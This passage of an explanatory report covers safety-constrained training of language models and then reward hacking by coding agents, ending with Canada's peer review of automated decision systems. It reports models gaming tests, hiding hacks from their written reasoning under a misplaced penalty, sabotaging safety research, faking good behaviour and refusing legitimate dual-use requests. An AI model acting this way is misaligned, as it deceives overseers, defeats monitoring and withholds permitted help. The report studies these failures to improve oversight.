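A limit of zero on any of the first four rows would rule this chatbot out.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) generalises this idea. Its method, RAD, sorts the harm scores of the new model and the original model from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. Developers choose how much each position counts, and the weighted improvement must reach a minimum. The method counts only the positions where the new model is better, so with equal weights, large improvements among ordinary answers can meet the minimum even if the worst answers become more harmful.

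Several weightings of the costs were tested on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. When only the worst costs counted, as in CVaR, 97% of answers were safe according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The average cost was still higher than with Safe RLHF, so choosing by average cost alone would have favored the model with more harmful answers. Equal weights gave 92% safe answers, and concentrating the weight on a single point of the cost distribution gave 88%, with large differences between runs.

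The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, and its advantage nearly disappeared on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that neither method had used in training. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose the CVaR version's answers 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9% of the time, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. Some other weightings that emphasised the worst costs did better on HarmBench.

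Learning from rare answers also takes many samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that a simple method aimed at the worst 1% of answers discards the other 99%. Testing has a similar problem, because if a model gives a disastrous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts have a 90% chance of missing it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which such answers are common, and then correcting for how much less likely they are in the original model.

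### High-confidence tests

Even a limit on the average may fail on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian safety test to Safe RLHF, based on an upper bound on the model's average cost. For *m* answers to held-back prompts, the bound is:

average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m)

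The value of t depends on the confidence required and is about 1.29 for 90% confidence and 100 answers. The chatbot with 99 mild answers and one terrible one has a standard deviation of 5.1, so its bound is −0.49 + 1.29 × 0.51, or +0.17, and it fails the test. With 10,000 answers in the same proportions, 100 of them terrible, the bound is −0.42 and the chatbot passes. The test protects against a lucky sample but still lets harmless answers offset harmful ones.

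The training stage offers some indirect protection against extreme answers. To make a pass more likely, it limits the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and one extreme answer greatly increases the standard deviation.

In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned a model that violated the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable support for the guarantee, although the trials reused the same data and were not fully independent. In another experiment, with one run per limit, both methods satisfied limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the high-confidence version satisfied −9 and −12. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful when some users look for prompts that defeat the safeguards.

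### OpenAI's safe-completion training

All these methods quantify harm and limit it. OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the earlier practice as refusal training. The model learned to judge from the request whether the user's intentions were acceptable, and either answered fully or refused.

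Refusal training made the outcome depend heavily on wording. In one example, OpenAI's o3 was given two prompts for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. It gave full calculations for the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Refusal training works especially badly for dual-use questions, such as many in biology and computer security, where the same information can serve legitimate and harmful purposes.

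Safe-completion training judges the model's answer rather than the user's request. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that the test is whether a response would make harm materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of common methods, but not with usable instructions. It should still refuse anyone who states a clear intention to cause harm.

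The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, is 1 for an answer that complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the answer does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative. The reward is their product:

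r = h × s

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but their reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, which is not a constraint. The table compares this product with two other rules, using invented answers.

| Answer | h | s | Product | Average of h and s | Helpfulness, with s at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Not allowed |
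| Full answer, minor violation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Not allowed |
| Safe but partial answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The product discourages severe violations better than the average does, because they score zero. But it still gives a higher score to the full answer with a minor violation than to the safe partial answer, because doubling helpfulness outweighs a 40% drop in the safety score. A constraint would exclude the full answer no matter how helpful it was. If most violations have safety scores close to zero, the product behaves much like a constraint.

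With a product, the reward also can't fall below zero, so a disastrous answer earns the same as a harmless answer that helps nobody. Safe RLHF can give a disastrous answer a much higher cost than a mildly harmful one, but the product gives both a reward of zero once s has reached zero.

### What the comparison with refusal training found

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training twice. In a controlled experiment, they trained two models similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The second comparison shows how released products behave, but GPT-5 Thinking was also more capable and had different training data, so safe-completion training can't explain the whole difference.

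An AI grader assessed answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled experiment, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and openly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the extra failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

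People then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled experiment: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

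The controlled experiment is good evidence that safe completion makes models more helpful without making them less safe overall, but the size of the gain is less certain. Under the AI grader's scoring rules, a bare refusal got the lowest helpfulness score and a refusal with safety advice got a higher one. This helps explain the largest reported improvement, a gain of more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. The human comparison did not use that scale and still found a large gain. Neither experiment compared maximizing the product of the helpfulness and safety scores with using a safety constraint, so OpenAI's results do not show which approach is better.

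Outside tests have been less encouraging. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that accept both images and text. GPT-5 models gave safe completions more often than any others, but only 7.9% of the time on average. The smallest version had the highest rate, at 12.9%, but minor changes to the prompts disrupted its behaviour.

### When the cost model is wrong

Every limit described so far depends on a model's estimate of harm. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of test answers correctly. Suppose such a model misjudges 14% of harmful answers and 14% of harmless ones. If 2.45% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, the cost model will flag about 16% of all its answers, and most of those will be harmless. The chatbot would then exceed a 5% limit on flagged answers, even though fewer than 5% of its answers are harmful.

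*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) found that this kind of measurement error can make a safety limit almost useless. Han trained a small image-and-text model to give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. An existing open model estimated both rates. It ranked answers well, but it put the refusal rate on legitimate requests at 18% when the true rate was 2%.

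The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, and training pushed the model to refuse less even though it already refused very little, which worked against the limit on harm. In general, if an estimate is too high by b, the multiplier steers the true rate towards the limit minus b. Here that was 10% − 16%, or −6%, which no model can reach. An estimate that is too low steers the true rate above the limit and can switch the constraint off.

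Han also found a flaw in combining limits with GRPO, a popular training method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. GRPO usually divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose two answers to a harmful request have estimated harm of 0.2 and 0.6. With no multiplier, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. With a multiplier of 4, they are 0 and −2. After standardising, both pairs become +1 and −1, so the multiplier has no effect on what the model learns. In Han's runs, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm stayed at 10.2%, slightly worse than without any limit.

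*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) had proposed avoiding this problem by standardising each reward separately before applying the multiplier. Han adopted this method and corrected the estimates using a few hundred labelled answers. The table gives averages over three runs on prompts the model had not seen in training.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of legitimate requests that look risky |
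|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with uncorrected estimates | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with corrected estimates | 4.8% | 4.0% |

This is among the most useful recent results because correcting the estimates more than tripled the reduction in harm while the reward and limits stayed the same (last two rows). The model had only two billion parameters, and nobody has shown the same effect in a leading commercial system. The limit also predicted behaviour on new prompts imperfectly. In runs with corrected estimates, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%, the last of which exceeded its limit.

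Constraints are easier to enforce when a program can check the answer. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* trained models to solve school mathematics problems in as few words as possible, with correctness as a constraint. A model with seven billion parameters answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% under a method that combined the same goals into one reward without a constraint. The combined reward had let the model shorten its answers even when this made more of them wrong.

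### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refuses everything satisfies any limit on harm. The helpfulness objective should prevent this, but training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse innocent ones too. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) calls this side effect the safety tax. Han's second limit caps refusals of risky-looking but legitimate requests at 10%. These refusals roughly tripled but stayed well below the cap. With only a limit on harm, developers would have had no agreed threshold for too many refusals.

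Two limits can also conflict, because some requests are hard even for people to classify. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on questions from biological research, including dual-use ones. GPT-5.5 refused 87.2% of the dual-use questions outright and partially answered only 6.8%. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus refused all of them. Yuan and colleagues had presented biology as a field where limited answers could replace blanket refusals. GPT-5.5's results suggest that this approach either did not carry over to these questions or gave way to stricter rules. Refusing may still be the right choice if a single mistake could contribute to a biological attack.

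The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety. Among models that refused fewer than half of the dual-use questions, some left details out of their answers for safety reasons, while others just answered. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses a more informative test, which keeps the task roughly the same, changes the user's apparent intention from benign to ambiguous to malicious, and checks whether the model adjusts how much help it gives.

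### Who sets the limit

The Safe RLHF researchers chose the 14 categories of harm, the instructions for annotators and the limits for the three rounds (0, −3 and −3). One category was controversial topics and politics, so an annotator could mark a fair discussion of a divisive issue as unsafe. Someone who cares about free expression might object to that category far more than to the limit. A limit of −3 would be hard for an outsider to debate, because the number is a point on a scale specific to the cost model.

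Han's limits are easier to discuss because a regulator or a hospital can judge whether a chatbot should help with at most 10% of harmful requests, and might well want a much lower figure. But the percentage depends on which requests the developer tests, so a model can meet the limit on crude requests and exceed it on skilful ones.

OpenAI writes the policy that defines a safe answer, and its graders apply that policy during training and testing. People also judged the answers without seeing the policy, which was a useful check because they could have disagreed with it. But they assessed finished answers and had no say in what the policy counted as safe. The product reward also has no stated limit that anyone outside the company could propose changing.

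Some newer methods let whoever runs the model choose the limit after training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes the CVaR fraction as an input, so a medical service could concentrate on the worst 1% of answers while a creative writing tool used a larger fraction. In the paper's experiments, this model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the limit while the model generates answers. In the most successful version, the model writes several candidates, and the program picks one based on its reward minus a multiplier times its cost.

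This flexibility suits businesses with different needs and avoids retraining a model whenever a limit changes. It is less suitable for preventing harm to third parties. If individual users could choose their own level of risk, as Liu and colleagues suggest, a user who wants dangerous instructions would choose the loosest setting available. The developer or a regulator would still have to decide how loose that setting can be.

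## Coding agents that game their tests, and penalties that miss

Han's safety limits misfired because the model that estimated harm was often wrong. Code seems easier to judge, because a computer can run it and check the result. Developers train coding models by reinforcement learning on tasks that come with tests. Each test runs the model's program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer, and the model receives a reward if the tests pass.

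Tests cost little to run, so a company can score millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them. Flattery, which could raise a person's rating of a ChatGPT answer, also doesn't help a program pass. But passing the tests is only a proxy for working correctly.

### Earning the reward without solving the task

Suppose a model has to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and the tests use 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that only stores those four years and their answers will pass. So will one that rewrites the test file to accept any answer, or one that ends the test run early with the signal that normally means success. These are all reward hacking. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is just a mistake. It fails on 1900, but would pass if the tests left that year out.

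METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task's setup. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that the models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so misunderstanding what users wanted doesn't explain the behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a case in which Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks.

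Even a shortcut that is rare at first can become the model's usual approach during training. Suppose genuine attempts at a difficult task succeed 20% of the time, while a shortcut always works but appears in only 1% of attempts. In a simple form of training, developers keep the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them. Shortcuts succeed five times as often as genuine attempts, so each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by five. The model takes the shortcut in 5% of attempts after one round, 56% after three and 97% after five.

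If genuine attempts succeeded 90% of the time, shortcuts would take 44 rounds to make up half of all attempts. If a faulty test made the task impossible, only shortcuts would earn any reward. Agents therefore learn to cheat much faster on hard or broken tasks than on easy ones.

Real training uses more complicated updates, but the same thing happens. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could earn its reward either by solving programming problems or by overwriting the function that ran the tests. In every run, it learned to overwrite the function within about 100 training steps, without being told to. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause.

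An ordinary coding score can't distinguish a hack from a solution. *EvilGenie* (2025) therefore adapts problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark to give models many ways to pass the tests without writing a correct program, then checks whether they cheated.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Training a model to do one bad thing can change how it behaves elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cheating on coding tests may therefore matter to more than the people who need working code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model in 2025 to write insecure code. The model then began to give immoral answers on unrelated subjects, including money-making tips that all involved theft and violence.

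Evans's team had chosen harmful training data on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking in more realistic training could have a similar effect. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

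The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and fake good behaviour, although it was never rewarded for any of these in the coding tasks. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversations but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks, where a model acts through software tools. Three changes worked better:

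- preventing the model from reward hacking in the first place
- using more varied situations in safety training
- telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting reduced the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on nearly every task. A likely explanation is that rewarding a shortcut also rewards breaking rules only when the shortcut is forbidden. The method doesn't repair the objective, so developers still have to fix the tests if they want working programs.

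The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can spread, but weaker evidence of how often it spreads in normal training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks and chose vulnerable tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, says that small changes to the company's production training have not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. It also says that Mythos Preview is much more capable than the Claude Sonnet 4 models in the study, so the finding may not carry over to it.

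A later Anthropic experiment found a narrower effect. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find and called it Hacker Opus. According to Astral Codex Ten, it cheated on many graded tasks but was no worse than the regular Opus model elsewhere. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do harmful things it otherwise refused if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

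The two experiments used different models and training tasks, so we can't tell from comparing them why the misbehaviour spread further in the first. The Hacker Opus result is still worrying for anyone who uses such a model as an agent, because much ordinary work involves a visible check, such as a test suite or a reviewer's checklist.

### How often current models cheat

In early December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking by recording how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

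| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions". At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

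These rates are averages across scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, a rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others, and a rate of 4.1% could mean that it cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the others. A company choosing an agent would need to know which scenarios it cheated in, as well as the overall rate.

The rates also depend on what counts as cheating and how evaluators find it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses a language model to search records of the tested model's reasoning and actions, and calls its figures lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

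Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 new benchmarks developed with Nvidia. That could look like a conflict of interest, but Nvidia's models were among those that cheated most. The tracker tests finished models, so its results don't show which training changes made OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheat less.

### A penalty on the wrong thing

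One way to reduce cheating is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model takes a shortcut. Modern models usually write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text may openly describe the shortcut. If the penalty is triggered by the description instead of the act, it changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

Suppose a genuine attempt succeeds 60% of the time and earns 0.6 on average. A shortcut always passes the tests and earns 1, and the penalty is 0.5.

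| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty for the shortcut | Penalty for mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning does not mention | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The genuine attempt gets the highest reward if the penalty applies to the shortcut itself, but if the penalty applies to mentioning the shortcut, the agent gets the highest reward by taking it without mentioning it. A larger penalty doesn't help, and neither would a Lagrange multiplier. If the constraint limited how often the reasoning mentioned shortcuts, the multiplier would fall as the mentions disappeared, even if the cheating continued.

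Google made this kind of mistake in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

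- Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training.
- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last figure is a share of reward hacks, not of all tasks. If the model had hacked 5% of tasks at the start, a rate invented for illustration, unmentioned hacks would have made up about 0.6% of tasks. Assuming the number of hacks then grew by 26%, in line with the suspicious features, unmentioned hacks would have made up about 2.3% of tasks at the end. That is roughly four times the starting share, a larger increase than the rise from 11.2% to 36.4% suggests, but still a small fraction of tasks.

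The 61% fall probably reflects a change in vocabulary, with the model using fewer hacking terms even when it acknowledged a hack, rather than a 61% drop in the number of openly discussed hacks. At the start, the reasoning mentioned about 89 of every 100 hacks. If that number had fallen by 61%, to 35, and these were 63.6% of all hacks at the end, the total would have been only about 54. Hacking would have dropped by almost half, yet the suspicious features became more common. If the total instead rose to 126, the reasoning still mentioned about 80 hacks, only 10% fewer than at the start.

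In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from the scorer's view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, but not that it caused the extra hacking, because shortcuts can become more common in any training that rewards them. A team that judged its penalty only by the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

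### Reward code that could read the reasoning

Anthropic's error involved no deliberate penalty on reasoning. The company generally doesn't train its models to make their reasoning look a particular way, because it wants the text to remain useful evidence about what a model is doing. But in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error in some environments let the code that calculated the reward see the reasoning as well as the answer. (An environment is a training task together with the software that runs and scores it.)

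The error affected about 8% of training episodes, all of them in computer use through a graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the scorer was a reward model, which may give a higher score to reasoning that sounds careful or well-intentioned. The reward could therefore depend on how the model described its thinking, although it was meant to depend only on what the model did.

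Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the finished model, but thinks it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason without revealing that reasoning. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A useful first test would be to compare Mythos Preview's reasoning on the three affected kinds of task with its reasoning on other tasks, although any habit it learned on the affected tasks might have spread to the others.

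The AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this was at least the second such accident. An earlier, separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's reasoning samples to scoring, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the first accident. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed to scoring, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

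There are reasons not to make too much of the incident. Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview does not rely much on readable reasoning, and Redwood Research accepts that keeping reasoning readable was not a top priority. Redwood also suspects that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's. Still, the error went unnoticed through the training of several models, which is strong evidence that Anthropic lacked a reliable check on whether its reward code used only the intended information.

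### Checking that the objective is the intended one

Redwood Research proposes reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes contain reasoning that should be hidden, a sample of 100 will include about eight on average, and the chance of finding none is 0.02%. The person reading them must know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and a lack of that knowledge may have been part of the problem. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the same audit has a 1% chance of finding an example, and the team would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Because the smaller error was concentrated near the end of training, sampling more heavily from that stage would help.

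A second proposed test can run automatically. A program takes a completed episode, changes only the written reasoning, and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal variation between repeated calculations, the scorer is using the reasoning. Faults like Anthropic's occur in particular environments, so testing every environment would be more reliable than testing episodes drawn at random from the whole mix.

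Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of staff time, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, but even if they are several times too low, the staff time would cost little compared with training a leading model.

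Anthropic reviews environments before training for possible reward hacks and for inconsistencies between the prompt's instructions and the behavior rewarded. The company says this review found numerous problems, which it fixed, but it has not measured how many the review misses, and some faulty environments did get through. A separate review for environments that might reward a model for gaining power or influence found none of concern.

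During training, software monitors the episodes for reward hacks that the review missed. In a test on realistic examples, a key part of this system detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate them as a severe issue. It failed to flag one hack because an inoculation prompt had described the behaviour as permissible. Permitting a bad behaviour may stop it from spreading, but can also make it harder to count, so developers who use both monitoring and inoculation prompts need a separate record of which behaviours they permitted only for training.

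When the monitor finds a hack, Anthropic tries to fix the reward or the environment instead of penalising what the monitor flags. Suppose a monitor always catches nine kinds of hack and never catches a tenth. Penalising what it flags would discourage the nine, but the tenth would still earn its full reward, and the monitor would show no cheating even if the tenth continued. Google also avoids training directly against its monitors.

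Anthropic also changed the training of Mythos Preview after an internal pilot in which the model sometimes exceeded its permissions or took destructive shortcuts to finish a task. It added environments that penalise such behaviour and give no reward for completing the task. If these environments had also rewarded completion, a less visible version of the same behaviour could have received the highest reward, as in the table above. The company kept its main monitoring and audits separate from this work so that they could serve as a test set.

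Anthropic learned of the worst behaviour in the early pilot from staff use, not from its evaluations. Similarly, some of OpenAI's testers had noticed a fault that didn't show up in its metrics. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't know how risky the model was when it first let staff use it. It gave its internal Stress-Testing Team access to the unredacted risk report and promised access to some external reviewers. These readers can challenge the company's conclusions, but they would need to inspect the reward code or samples of its inputs to find a mistake like the exposed reasoning themselves.

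## Peer review before launch in Canada, and how other reviews compare

If an automated system helps a Canadian federal department make decisions about people and could have more than a minor effect, the department must have qualified people who did not build the system review its design. It must also publish the findings before launch. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself which outsiders may examine its models.

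The peer review rule comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government introduced in 2019. The directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that officials use to make an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a visa. This includes fixed sets of rules as well as neural networks.

Early versions of the directive didn't say when peer review should happen and let departments keep it private. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, policy staff at the Secretariat, criticised both gaps in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They also found that some departments had published their impact assessments only after the systems were in use. The government closed the gaps in April 2023, released a guide for reviewers in January 2025 and amended the directive again that June, according to its *Progress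 on AI in government*.

### The score that decides whether anyone reviews a system

A department first completes an online questionnaire, described on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and the 41 about safeguards are worth up to 77. If the department gets at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting percentage sets the impact level.

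| Level | Score | Expected impact | Reviewers | Approval to operate (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | At least one | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High | At least one | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | At least two | Treasury Board |

The deduction can remove the need for a review. A system with 48 risk points scores 28%, which is level II. If its department also earns 62 points for safeguards, the deduction leaves 40.8 risk points, or 24%, which is level I. The same can happen to any system with 44 to 49 risk points. Giving credit for safeguards makes sense, but here the credit can remove the reviewer, who is best placed to check that the safeguards exist.

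The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it can give a department a lower impact level because it knows less about its system. Reviewers must check the answers and confirm the level, but systems rated level I have no reviewer, so a mistake in their rating could go unnoticed.

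The level depends largely on the decision at stake, so a system that learns from data may not need review even when a simpler one does. Canada's Employment Insurance programme uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to help with a backlog of benefit recalculations, according to the Government of Canada's *Employment Insurance Machine Learning Workload* (2024). The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model put it at level I, so it needed no peer review, whereas a work-permit system with no machine learning did. This can be reasonable, because a simple rule that decides who gets a permit may do more harm than a complicated model that sorts paperwork. But it also means that a model with a badly chosen training target could go into use without any outside expert having seen it.

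### Who reviews, and what they receive

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and work, in a technical field or a field such as ethics or privacy. They can come from government, universities, civil society or private companies. The department chooses them and may pay them, as Meta did with the firm that checked its advertising system.

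Reviewers must declare conflicts of interest, including payment, earlier work on the system, and personal or institutional ties to the department. If the department can't resolve a conflict, it must find another reviewer. The guide recommends choosing reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work.

The department gives reviewers the completed questionnaire and documents about the system, its data and its tests for bias. The suggested documents cover the type of model, the alternatives that developers considered, their approach to tuning and optimisation, and the performance metrics. Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, but they don't have to reproduce its results. In the Government of Canada's *Peer Review Report Template*, the department writes the background section, which covers what the system decides and whom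 it affects, so reviewers start from the department's account of what the system is for.

In their report, the reviewers separate major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department responds by saying what it will change or why it rejects a recommendation. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme considers the report and the response before launch. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary, but need not publish its response.

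Reviewers therefore can't stop a launch. The assistant deputy minister can, but also runs the programme that would use the system. When Bitar and colleagues wrote their report, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive.

### A review of work permits

International Experience Canada gives work permits to young people from partner countries. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, built a system that finds routine applications and automatically approves their eligibility. Officers still check whether each applicant is admissible to Canada and make the final decision. Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed the system before its launch in November 2023.

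IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* summarises the reviewers' findings. The system has no training objective, because it applies the same eligibility criteria that officers already used. The reviewers called its performance "highly accurate" and had no significant concerns, but the summary doesn't give an accuracy figure or explain how accuracy was measured. The reviewers also read an analysis of how the system might affect different groups, but the summary doesn't compare error rates across groups, such as applicants of different nationalities.

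The reviewers recommended that IRCC state more clearly who would monitor the system after launch and how it would train officers not to rely on it too much. IRCC revised its monitoring plan and named the teams responsible. Under the plan, staff fully reassess a random sample of applications twice a week, and a data team produces weekly statistics. IRCC also described its existing training. The summary records no change to the rules.

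How many mistakes the random checks can find depends on the sample size, which IRCC does not give. If 1% of automatic approvals are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

The reviewers' main worry was that officers would be less strict with applicants whose eligibility the system had already approved. IRCC keeps the system's rules out of the user manual, but this doesn't hide the result from an officer who knows an approval was automatic. The random checks would be a better safeguard if the staff doing them didn't know what the system had decided.

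IRCC also recognised the opposite risk, that officers might refuse more of the remaining applications. The refusal rate alone would be a poor test of this. For example, suppose officers would refuse 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the system approves 500 of the other 900. Officers then refuse 100 of the remaining 500, so their refusal rate rises from 10% to 20% even though no applicant's outcome has changed. IRCC would have to compare similar applications from before and after the launch.

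### A review of visa applications

IRCC's system for visitor visas is a better test of whether reviewers examine an objective, because its models are trained on past cases. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* reports that the department began using the system in 2018 for applications from China and India. In January 2022 the department updated the models for those two countries and added a third model for all other countries. The models sort applications for officers and automatically approve the eligibility of straightforward ones.

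The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the system in 2018. IRCC's *Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) acknowledges that this review does not cover everything in the directive, which came later. The review also can't have covered the updated models or the third model.

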